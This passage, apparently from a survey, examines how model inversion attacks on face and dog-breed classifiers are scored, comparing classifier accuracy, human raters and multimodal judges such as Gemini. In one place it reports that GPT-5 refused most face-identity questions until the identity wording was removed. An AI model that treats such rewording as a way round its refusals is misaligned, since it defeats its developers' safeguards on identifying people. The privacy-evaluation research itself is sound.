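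For ordinary objects, annotators labelled each reconstruction from a list of up to 20 classes or answered "none". A reconstruction counted as a leak if its label matched the original's. For CelebA faces and dog breeds, which are hard to name from a list, annotators saw the original and the reconstruction together and said whether they showed the same person or breed. The researchers mixed in reconstructions of other originals to counter any bias towards one answer. Five annotators judged each image, and the majority answer determined the result.

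Sun and colleagues then ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked and compared the human ranking with each automatic one, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

| Dataset | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
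| Imagenette (objects) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On CelebA, ranking the 14 classifiers by PSNR reversed the human order for 20 of the 91 pairs, and ranking them by LPIPS reversed it for 25. These counts assume that higher PSNR and lower LPIPS indicate more leakage. Someone using PSNR to choose the safer of two face classifiers would therefore have disagreed with the annotators more than a fifth of the time. The FID ranking was almost unrelated to the human one.

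SemSim, the last column, is Sun and colleagues' own measure, and it learns from the human answers. Each training example consists of an original x, a reconstruction x⁺ that people recognised and another, x⁻, that they did not. A ResNet-50 network learns features that minimise

max[ d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α, 0 ]

where d is distance in the network's features and α is a margin. This pulls recognisable reconstructions towards the original and pushes unrecognisable ones away. SemSim is then the distance between a new reconstruction and its original. For each row of the table, the researchers trained it on the other four datasets, so its advantage does not come from having seen the same kind of image. On CelebA, it reversed 14 pairs. It also agreed with people better than the other measures did on three attacks that were absent from its training.

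SemSim would need further testing before anyone used it for model inversion. Gradient attacks tend to fail by producing blurred or broken pictures, but an attack with a generative prior can fail by producing a sharp portrait of the wrong person. A network that has learned to reject blurred or broken pictures may not reject such a portrait.

In the same study, ordinary classifiers also agreed fairly well with people. When Sun and colleagues used a CIFAR-100 classifier with 82% test accuracy as the judge, τ was 0.70, close to SemSim's 0.71. A classifier with 65% accuracy gave 0.50. This supports the idea behind attack accuracy and the requirement that E be highly accurate. But a gradient attack is designed to match the gradients of one image rather than maximise the score for a class, so it may produce fewer of the false positives that inflate attack accuracy.

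### Same person, yes or no

Nguyen and colleagues used people to evaluate model inversion on a much larger scale. They trained four vision-language models to answer "Who is the person in the image?" with a name. Their attack searches a generator's outputs for a face that makes the model answer with the target's name. Mechanical Turk workers then saw one reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and had up to 60 seconds to say whether the reconstruction showed the same person.

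The table compares the share of "yes" answers with two automatic measures of the same attack.

| Target model | Private data | People answering "yes" | Top-1 attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | FaceScrub | 56.93% | 37.62% | 0.73 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | FaceScrub | 57.22% | 14.62% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | FaceScrub | 54.48% | 13.21% | 1.13 |
| InternVL2.5 | FaceScrub | 53.42% | 25.05% | 0.92 |
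| LLaVA-v1.6 | CelebA | 61.21% | 45.25% | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | Stanford Dogs | 55.42% | 56.15% | – |

The paper reports 4,240 participants for FaceScrub, 8,000 for CelebA and 960 for Stanford Dogs, but these are probably numbers of judgements. The attack keeps eight final images per class, and multiplying the 530, 1,000 and 120 classes by eight gives those totals. The percentages are also consistent with this reading, since each equals a whole number of successes out of the total, such as 2,414 out of 4,240 (56.93%).

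If each image received only one judgement, no second opinion could correct a careless answer. If the eight images of one person always succeeded or failed together, the standard error for FaceScrub would be about 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.8, and the differences between the four models could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the human scores on FaceScrub hardly vary, while attack accuracy ranges from 13% to 38% and the FaceNet distance from 0.73 to 1.13. Perhaps E and FaceNet missed good likenesses from some of the models, or perhaps workers said "yes" to about half of whatever they saw. Trials that showed reconstructions beside the wrong person's photographs could have distinguished between these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues describe none. A score of 55% would be weak evidence of a leak if workers also said "yes" in 40% of such trials, but strong evidence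 if they did so in only 5%.

### Asking which image is better

In many studies, people compare attacks, which is easier than deciding whether a face is the right one. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), workers saw five photographs of a person and chose the closer of two reconstructions. They preferred the new attack to an older one 64.3% of the time. In a similar comparison in *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024), 20 people judged 50 identities and preferred the paper's own method 74.4% of the time.

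These figures measure how often people preferred one attack's images to the other's, not how often they recognised the target. The two shares always add up to 100%, even if neither attack produces a face that looks like the target. A preference of 74% could mean that one attack recovers most faces and the other few, or that both fail but one produces hair closer to the target's.

For 60 people in FaceScrub, Qiu and colleagues asked 160 participants to pick the three reconstructions most like the private photographs. Participants selected 56.4% of the images from the Plug & Play attack and 41.9% of those from IF-GMI. In Smith and colleagues' experiments on an undefended classifier, IF-GMI had the higher attack accuracy. The two studies used different images and target models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason to compare attack accuracy and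 human selection rates on the same images.

The wording of the question also matters, because an image can look realistic without looking like the target. In *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023), participants ranked realism and identity separately. One older method ranked higher than the paper's new method on average realism but preserved identity less well. Asking only which image was "better" would have mixed the two judgements.

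Image quality may affect how sure people feel, even when the question is about identity. In the study of 200 participants described above, participants expressed some confidence in 94% of their answers about the sharper images from the Vec2Face method, compared with 85% for Eigenfaces, although they matched the Eigenfaces images more successfully. Researchers should therefore score whether answers are correct and treat confidence separately.

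### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Treating human answers as the truth assumes that people can tell whether two pictures show the same person. They are bad at this when they don't know the person. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, put the average error rate at 20% to 30%. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that error rates can reach 20% even when the photographs are high-quality, with uniform lighting and similar poses.

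Experienced professionals still make errors when matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested officers with more than eight years' experience on average. When 30 of them compared a person standing at their desk with a recent photograph, they rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of those showing someone else. The researchers chose each impostor from only 17 people of the same sex, so a determined fraudster might have found a closer match.

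In a second test, officers and students compared photographs taken at different times, some of them two years apart. Across both groups, participants recognised 70.9% of same-person pairs and correctly rejected 89.4% of different-person pairs. Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests.

Look-alikes make the task much harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces closest to each applicant. In half the line-ups, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Students had to find it or say it was absent, and they were right only 45.1% of the time with adult faces. Passport officers did no better, but a small group of specialist examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points.

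The table combines these results with those of Towler and colleagues. Super-recognisers are people with exceptional natural ability.

| Test | Untrained people | Passport officers | Forensic examiners | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs photographed minutes apart | 81% | 79% | – | – |
| Line-up of eight look-alikes | 46% | no better | 69% | 76% |
| Difficult forensic pairs | 76% | – | 91% | 88% |

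The last row gives the probability that a person rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair, so guessing would score 50%. It is not a share of correct answers.

The look-alike results are probably the most relevant to model inversion, since failed reconstructions may share the target's age, sex and hair. Crowd workers who are good at telling random strangers apart could still accept many of these reconstructions as the target.

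### Correcting for human error

The formula given earlier for E's errors also applies to people. If raters miss a share m of the genuine reconstructions and accept a share f of the failures, the genuine share is

s = (share accepted − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose raters accept 57% of an attack's images.

| Raters' errors | Missed (m) | Wrongly accepted (f) | Genuine share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the second passport test | 29% | 11% | 77% |
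| More willing to say "yes" | 20% | 30% | 54% |
| Often fooled by look-alikes | 10% | 50% | 18% |

Raters could give the same answers whether the attack recovered more than three quarters of the faces or fewer than one in five, so researchers have to measure the raters' errors within the study.

Researchers can estimate f by showing raters reconstructions of one person beside photographs of another, as Sun and colleagues did, and choosing two people who look alike. Estimating m is harder, because nobody knows in advance which reconstructions are genuine. Pairs of real photographs of the same person give a rough lower limit for m, since raters probably miss at least as many likenesses in generated images.

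Whether a rater's error makes the label wrong also depends on the harm being studied. A rater who rejects a good likeness is mistaken if the aim is to measure whether the image shows the target's face. But if the aim is to measure whether a stranger could identify the target, the same rejection is evidence that a stranger might not.

People match familiar faces very accurately, as White and colleagues note in their passport study, so friends or colleagues may still recognise a person whom strangers fail to identify from a reconstruction. Crowd studies may mix familiar and unfamiliar viewers, since CelebA and FaceScrub contain celebrities whom some workers will know. Asking workers whether they already know the person would let researchers report results for each group separately. A study of private individuals could recruit consenting volunteers and show the reconstructions to their acquaintances.

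### Disagreement and cost

Raters often disagree about reconstructions. In a study by Ho and colleagues, four people judged each of 300 images and split evenly on 85, not far below the roughly 110 expected from random answers. Ho and colleagues discarded these images, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the hardest cases. Researchers who do this should report how many images they removed and how the result would change if those images all counted as successes or all as failures.

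Combining answers from more raters reduces errors. If each rater has a 20% chance of error and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 10% of the time and a majority of five 6%. Real errors are not independent, because a good look-alike fools many people. Still, in the difficult forensic test, laboratories that submitted group decisions scored 97.4%, against 91.0% for individual examiners, though some of the difference may have come from the laboratories' tools and procedures.

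A graded scale captures more information than a forced "yes" or "no". Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, used a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". Examiners used the whole scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end. Examiners also agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did. Towler and colleagues also found that super-recognisers leaned towards "same person", so an evaluation with talented raters still needs real non-matches.

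Long sessions and time pressure also reduce people's accuracy, especially on pairs of images that show different people. Short sessions are an easy remedy. For example, Fredrikson and colleagues limited each worker to three tasks per experiment.

The cost of human inspection depends mostly on how many images researchers test. Fredrikson and colleagues paid 8 cents per task, plus 5 cents for a correct answer. At up to 13 cents per judgement, having three raters judge 50 reconstructions of each of 530 people would cost up to about $10,000. Having three raters judge a random sample of 400 reconstructions, one per person, would cost up to about $160 and give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points for the attack's overall success rate, before allowing for rater error.

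Expert time is much more expensive than crowd workers' time. Forensic examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on 20 comparisons, so 400 images would take one examiner about 174 hours. Researchers could reserve experts for the images on which crowd workers disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to check for errors that the workers share.

### Images that need expert viewers

Lay viewers cannot judge every kind of image. Sun and colleagues' annotators found dog breeds hard to recognise, and the researchers attribute SemSim's lower agreement with people on that dataset to the resulting noise. They also warn that SemSim may do worse on medical images unless it is trained on suitable human labels.

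Crowd workers could judge whether a reconstructed image looks like a chest X-ray, but not whether it shows the right condition. Radiologists could judge the condition, but a match would not establish that information about any one patient had leaked.

To test for such a leak, researchers could show radiologists a reconstruction alongside the closest private scan and several scans of other patients who have the same condition. The radiologists would say which scan, if any, came from the same patient. Diagnosis doesn't normally require this skill, so the researchers should first test the radiologists on pairs of real scans. If they cannot match those, their failure to match a reconstruction would not be evidence that the model is safe.

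## Multimodal models as judges of reconstructions

Paying people to inspect every reconstruction is too expensive for studies that produce tens of thousands of them. Ho and colleagues instead use a multimodal judge, a general model that takes images and text as input. Unlike the evaluation classifier, E, the judge compares the reconstruction with photographs of the target and can classify them as showing different people.

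### One face, four photographs and a yes-or-no question

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take one reconstruction and call it Image A.
2. Choose four private photographs of the target at random and call them Set B.
3. Combine them in one picture and ask Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, "Does Image A depict the same individual as the images in Set B?"
4. Count each "yes" as a success and report the percentage of successes.

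A fixed instruction tells Gemini to act as an expert in face recognition, to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no.

Ho and colleagues first tested this on real photographs. When both sides showed the same person, Gemini answered "yes" for 94.88% of CelebA pairs and 93.84% of FaceScrub pairs. When they showed different people, it answered "yes" for 8.25% of CelebA pairs and 4.41% of FaceScrub pairs. (The published "yes" and "no" shares for same-person FaceScrub pairs add up to only 97%, so one may be a misprint.) A similar test on dog breeds gave "yes" rates of 90.08% for matching pairs and 1.25% for non-matching ones.

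They also tried OpenAI's GPT-5, which refused to answer most of the questions. Removing the wording about identity ended nearly all the refusals.

| GPT-5 prompt | Pairs | Yes | No | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Same person | 17.50% | 2.67% | 79.83% |
| Original | Different people | 0.09% | 23.04% | 76.86% |
| Identity wording removed | Same person | 95.19% | 2.87% | 1.94% |
| Identity wording removed | Different people | 5.57% | 93.32% | 1.11% |

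Counting refusals as "no" would put GPT-5's recognition rate under the original prompt at 17.5%, but the rate was 87% among the same-person pairs it answered. The new wording may also have changed the standard GPT-5 applied. Among the different-person pairs it answered, the share of "yes" rose from 0.4% to 5.6%, perhaps because GPT-5 is more likely to judge general resemblance when the question doesn't mention identity. The pairs it answered under the original prompt may also have been easier.

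Each Gemini query cost about $0.0003, so judging 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21. Fredrikson and colleagues paid people up to 13 cents per judgement, about 450 times as much. At Gemini's price, researchers can judge every image instead of a sample, which nearly eliminates sampling error but doesn't reduce the judge's mistakes. The benchmark photographs are already public. The owner of a private dataset, however, would have to send four photographs from it to an outside company with every query, or run a suitable model itself.

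### Choosing the closest of six reconstructions

*SoK* instead uses a multimodal model to compare reconstructions from different classifiers. The researchers chose 1,000 photographs that appeared in all six CelebA training sets from their coverage test, which range from 1,000 to 20,000 images. For each photograph and each classifier, they kept the reconstruction with the highest PSNR relative to that photograph. They then showed GPT-4o each photograph with its six reconstructions and asked five times which was most similar.

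The table gives the number of photographs for which each training set won the most votes. Random choices would give each about 167.

| Attack | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 349 | 182 | 188 | 133 | 94 | 54 |
| Chen and colleagues | 303 | 157 | 227 | 188 | 90 | 35 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 325 | 133 | 162 | 192 | 120 | 68 |

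GPT-4o chose reconstructions from the smallest training set most often and those from the largest least often. FID gave almost the opposite result for Yuan and colleagues' attack, improving from 128 with 1,000 training images to 85 with 20,000. FID compares whole collections of images, while GPT-4o compared each reconstruction with one photograph. With 1,000 training images, the classifier had only one photograph of each person, so a reconstruction was more likely to resemble that photograph.

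The individual choices were unstable. GPT-4o gave the same answer all five times for only 21% to 33% of the photographs, depending on the attack, although this is far more than random guessing would produce. InternVL 2.5 and Claude 3.7 also favoured the smallest training set on a variant of Yuan and colleagues' attack, but InternVL gave the same answer every time for only 7% of the photographs.

*SoK* does not describe shuffling the six images, so a preference for certain positions could have affected the votes. But a preference for the first position cannot explain all of them, because when the target model was a Swin transformer, the set of 2,000 images won 435 times and the set of 1,000 only 101 times.

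Like the human preference studies described earlier, this test always produces a winner, even if none of the six faces looks like the target. It also uses the private photographs to select the candidates, so it measures the best match available rather than the one an attacker would choose. It is useful for comparing how closely different attacks' reconstructions match particular photographs, but it cannot give a success rate.

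### Re-scoring 27 experiments

Ho and colleagues used their yes-or-no test to re-score 27 setups, each a combination of an attack, a target model and datasets. Twenty-one were attacks on undefended face classifiers and four were attacks on defended ones. The other two were an attack that uses only the target model's labels and an attack on CIFAR-100, a dataset of ordinary objects. E's score was higher than Gemini's in all 27.

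The best-known example is the Plug & Play attack on a ResNet18 trained on FaceScrub. E assigned 91.39% of the reconstructions to the intended person, but Gemini accepted only 28.37%. The table lists this setup and seven others, with Gemini's results averaged over three runs. The last two columns treat Gemini's answers as correct.

| Attack and target model | Public data | E's score | Gemini's score | Genuine images accepted by E | Failures accepted by E |
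|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, ResNet18 | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.2% | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| Plug & Play, MaxViT | FFHQ | 79.5% | 30.3% | 84.5% | 77.3% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet18 | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.1% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet18 | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% | 88.6% | 72.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, VGG16 | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.5% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues, VGG16 | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.6% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
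| Chen and colleagues, VGG16 | CelebA | 73.1% | 69.4% | 74.6% | 69.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, VGG16 | FFHQ | 42.5% | 38.9% | 44.4% | 41.2% |

The first four rows are attacks on FaceScrub classifiers and the rest are attacks on CelebA classifiers. The difference between E's and Gemini's acceptance rates ranges from less than 4 points to more than 70. It is largest for MetFaces, the collection of faces from artworks, where E accepted nearly three quarters of the images and Gemini about one in 60.

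Gemini also scored Chen and colleagues' older attack far above Plug & Play. The attacks in the last four rows produce small, low-resolution images, while Plug & Play and IF-GMI produce large, detailed ones. A blurred face has fewer details that could rule out a match, so Gemini may accept such faces more readily. The table cannot confirm this because the datasets and attacks also differ. Researchers could test it by shrinking the Plug & Play images to the size of the low-resolution ones and having Gemini judge them again.

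### How many of E's hits are false positives

The gap between the two scores understates the disagreement, because E also rejects some images that Gemini accepts. The formula given earlier for E's errors separates the false positives from the genuine hits. With p for the genuine share, TPR for the share of genuine images that E accepts and FPR for the share of failures that it accepts, attack accuracy is p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR. For the Plug & Play attack on ResNet18, Gemini's labels give p = 0.2837, TPR = 0.9458 and FPR = 0.9009:

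0.2837 · 0.9458 + 0.7163 · 0.9009 ≈ 0.268 + 0.645 ≈ 0.914

By these labels, about 65 of E's 91 percentage points come from false positives and 27 from genuine reconstructions (the parts sum to 92 because of rounding).

TPR and FPR are also very close, differing by less than 9 points in 20 of the 21 attacks on undefended face classifiers. In three of them, E accepted failures slightly more often than genuine images. E may be unable to tell good reconstructions from bad ones, or Gemini's labels may be too noisy to show that it can.

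Random errors in a judge's labels make the evaluation classifier E's acceptance rates for genuine images and failures look closer than they are. Suppose half of an attack's images are genuine, and E accepts 95% of them and 35% of the failures. If the judge mislabels 30% of each kind at random, the images it labels genuine are 70% genuine and 30% failures, and the reverse is true of those it labels failures. E then appears to accept 77% of the genuine images and 53% of the failures, which reduces the measured gap from 60 points to 24.

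For ResNet18, the small gap gives little information about noise, because E rejected only 8.61% of the images. If 71.63% are failures, E accepted at least 88% of the failures, even if every image it rejected was a failure. The gap therefore could not have exceeded 12 points.

Chen and colleagues' attack on IR152, with FFHQ as public data, is more informative. E accepted 52% of the reconstructed images and Gemini 37%. If E had accepted everything that Gemini accepted, its TPR would have been 100% and its FPR only 24%. E's actual rates were 56% and 50%, so E and Gemini agreed only slightly more often than two unrelated judges would. At least one of them must have made many mistakes on these images.

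### Testing Gemini against human judgement

Ho and colleagues compared Gemini's answers with the human ratings mentioned earlier, which covered 300 reconstructions from ten setups. On the 215 images where at least three of the four raters agreed, Gemini answered "yes" for 95.16% of those the raters had accepted and 22.88% of those they had rejected.

These percentages correspond to 59 of the 62 images that people accepted and 35 of the 153 they rejected. Gemini therefore missed very few likenesses but accepted too many images, 94 in all, which is about 50% more than people did.

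Its false-positive rate was also three to five times as high as on real photographs. One reason may be that some failed reconstructions resemble the target, which also causes false positives among human judges. Optimised images can also mislead multimodal models. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the target vision-language model gave the intended name for more than 95% of the images from the best attacks, but crowd workers recognised far fewer.

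Another of Ho and colleagues' tables, also based on human judgement, gives Gemini a false-positive rate of 15.13% rather than 22.88%, and E the 43.70% noted earlier. The researchers do not explain why Gemini's two rates differ. They probably come from different sets of images, because neither 15.13% nor 43.70% corresponds to a whole number out of 153. Both would fit a set of 119 images that people had rejected, of which Gemini accepted 18 and E accepted 52. With samples this small, chance could account for the difference between Gemini's two rates.

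E's false-positive rate of 43.70% in the human comparison is harder to reconcile with the re-scoring. When Gemini's labels decide which images are failures, the rate is higher in 22 of the 27 setups and reaches 99% in one. The human comparison may have used more images from setups where E does well. If it also left out images on which people disagreed, the remaining failures would be the obvious ones, which E may reject more often. Even so, E accepted nearly three times as many of the failures in the human comparison as Gemini did.

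### Crowd workers gave much higher scores

*Uncovering the Limitations of Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, used crowd workers instead of Gemini as the reference. The workers saw the same layout, and each image appears to have received one answer.

The workers accepted 67.50% of the Plug & Play images from ResNet18, more than twice Gemini's share. E's false-positive rate was 89.04% with the workers' labels, as reported earlier for the transfer experiment, and 90.09% with Gemini's. But because the workers counted far fewer images as failures, false positives made up only 29 of E's 91 percentage points, compared with 65 under Gemini's labels. The choice of judge hardly changes E's false-positive rate here, but it greatly changes the estimated number of successful reconstructions.

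The crowd workers probably overstated the attacks' success. Across the 21 attacks on undefended face classifiers, they accepted between 54% and 79% of the images, including 62% of the MetFaces images that Gemini almost always rejected. In the later check with four raters per image, the raters clearly accepted only 62 of the 300 images. Even if all 85 images without enough agreement counted as successes, the total would be 49%, below the crowd's lowest rate of 54%. The comparison is rough because the later check covered only a sample of ten setups, but the crowd workers seem to have been more willing to answer "yes".

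Even if 67.5% of the ResNet18 images are genuine, as the crowd's generous labels indicate, E must have accepted at least 73% of the failures, because it rejected so few images overall.

Nguyen and colleagues also used a multimodal judge for their attacks on vision-language models. The table sets its FaceScrub scores beside those given earlier for E and the crowd workers:

| Target model | E | Multimodal judge | Crowd workers |
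|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 37.6% | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| InternVL2.5 | 25.1% | 55.1% | 53.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 14.6% | 47.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.2% | 32.0% | 54.5% |

Here E gave lower scores than the multimodal judge, the reverse of Ho and colleagues' results. E therefore does not always overstate an attack's success. One possible reason for the reversal is that E shares fewer learned features with a vision-language model than with another face classifier, so fewer false positives transfer to it. E may also have missed more good likenesses.

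E and the multimodal judge ranked the four models in the same order. This makes it more likely that the workers' answers were too noisy to separate the models, although two automatic judges can make the same mistake. On dog breeds, the multimodal judge accepted 78.1% of the reconstructions from LLaVA and the workers accepted 55.4%, so the judge was not always stricter than the workers.

### Correcting Gemini's score for its errors

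A judge with known error rates can still give a useful estimate after the correction given earlier for human raters. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models used as judges. The first set of human ratings gives m = 0.0484 for the genuine images that Gemini misses and f = 0.2288 for the failures that it accepts. For the Plug & Play attack on ResNet18, the result is

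(0.2837 − 0.2288) / (1 − 0.0484 − 0.2288) ≈ 0.076

The estimated success rate falls from 28.37% to about 7.6%. Most of Gemini's "yes" answers would then be mistakes, because Gemini accepts 23% of failures and failures are far more common than successes.

The corrected figure is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. Replacing 22.88% with the 15.13% from the other table gives 16.5%, and using Gemini's error rates on real FaceScrub photographs gives 26.8%. Even if 22.88% is the right rate for these images, it comes from only 153 failures, which gives the corrected figure a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 16%.

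A more basic problem appears when the same correction is applied to the MetFaces setup, where Gemini accepted 1.56% of the images:

(0.0156 − 0.2288) / 0.7228 ≈ −0.295

A success rate of −29.5% is impossible. If Gemini had accepted 22.88% of the failures in this setup, it would have accepted about 23% of the images even if every image were a failure. Its error rates here must therefore be very different from its average over the ten setups. An obvious explanation is that reconstructions in the style of paintings are easy to reject as photographs of the target.

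*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes how applying one set of error rates to several models can bias the comparison if the judge's error rates differ between them. The bias can become severe when 1 − m − f is small, which means the judge barely separates good cases from bad ones.

The pooled rates could be too high or too low for ResNet18. The 300 images came from setups with all three public datasets, including MetFaces. If Gemini rejected nearly all the MetFaces failures, it must have accepted more than 22.88% of the other failures. But if it made most of its mistakes on small, blurred CelebA images, its false-positive rate on the detailed Plug & Play images would be lower. The 7.6% is therefore no more reliable than the original 28.37%.

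Researchers could avoid this by measuring Gemini's errors separately for each setup, but the correction may not be worth the effort for an attack that rarely succeeds, because the human labels alone give a more precise estimate. If people label 400 reconstructions from one setup and accept 8% of them, that share estimates the attack's success rate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Using the same labels to estimate Gemini's false-positive rate, and then correcting its score for all 4,240 images, gives a standard error of about 2.8 points.

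### Which rankings hold up

Gemini's scores may show which of two models leaks more, even if the percentages are wrong. A correction that uses the same error rates for every model cannot change their order, because it only shifts and stretches the scores. The order can be wrong if Gemini's error rates differ between the two models' images or if the difference between their scores is too small.

E's scores suggest that ResNet18 leaks more than MaxViT under the Plug & Play attack (91.39% against 79.48%). Gemini's scores reverse the order, but by only 1.82 points. That gap is smaller than the 3.21-point spread in results when Ho and colleagues worded Gemini's question in three slightly different ways, such as asking whether the images "show the same person".

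Changing the wording would probably move both models' scores in the same direction, so the spread does not rule out a real difference. In three runs with the same question, Gemini's scores for each model varied by only a few tenths of a point. The crowd workers also placed MaxViT above ResNet18, by 3.3 points. But each person had eight reconstructions, and if these tended to succeed or fail together, either difference could be due to chance. There is good evidence that E's 12-point lead for ResNet18 is misleading, but not enough to establish that MaxViT leaks more.

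The results for defences are clearer. They come from the undefended ResNet101 and the four defended versions described earlier. TTS is the version that loses its skip connections only after a first stage of training.

| Target model | E | Gemini | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.7% | 28.7% | 74.3% |
| RoLSS | 43.5% | 19.5% | 57.5% |
| TTS | 42.5% | 18.4% | 64.2% |
| TL-DMI | 34.2% | 25.1% | 74.9% |
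| NegLS | 16.6% | 10.5% | 62.9% |

TL-DMI protects better than RoLSS and TTS according to E's scores, but it is the weakest of the four defences according to Gemini's. It cuts E's score by 60%, Gemini's by only about an eighth, and the crowd workers' hardly at all. On Gemini's measure, TL-DMI is 5.6 points behind RoLSS and 6.7 points behind TTS, and both gaps are larger than the spread from rewording the question. The crowd workers also found it the weakest, which makes Gemini's result more convincing.

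The comparison could still be wrong if Gemini is more lenient towards TL-DMI's failures. If it accepted them about seven percentage points more often than RoLSS's failures, that would be enough to produce the gap. To check, researchers could mix samples of reconstructions from both models and ask several people to rate each image without knowing which model it came from.

Choosing the strongest defence is harder, because E and Gemini both rate NegLS strongest, while the crowd workers accepted fewer images from RoLSS. As described earlier, the standard attack also searches badly against NegLS, so even a perfect judge of these images could have overestimated the protection NegLS gives.
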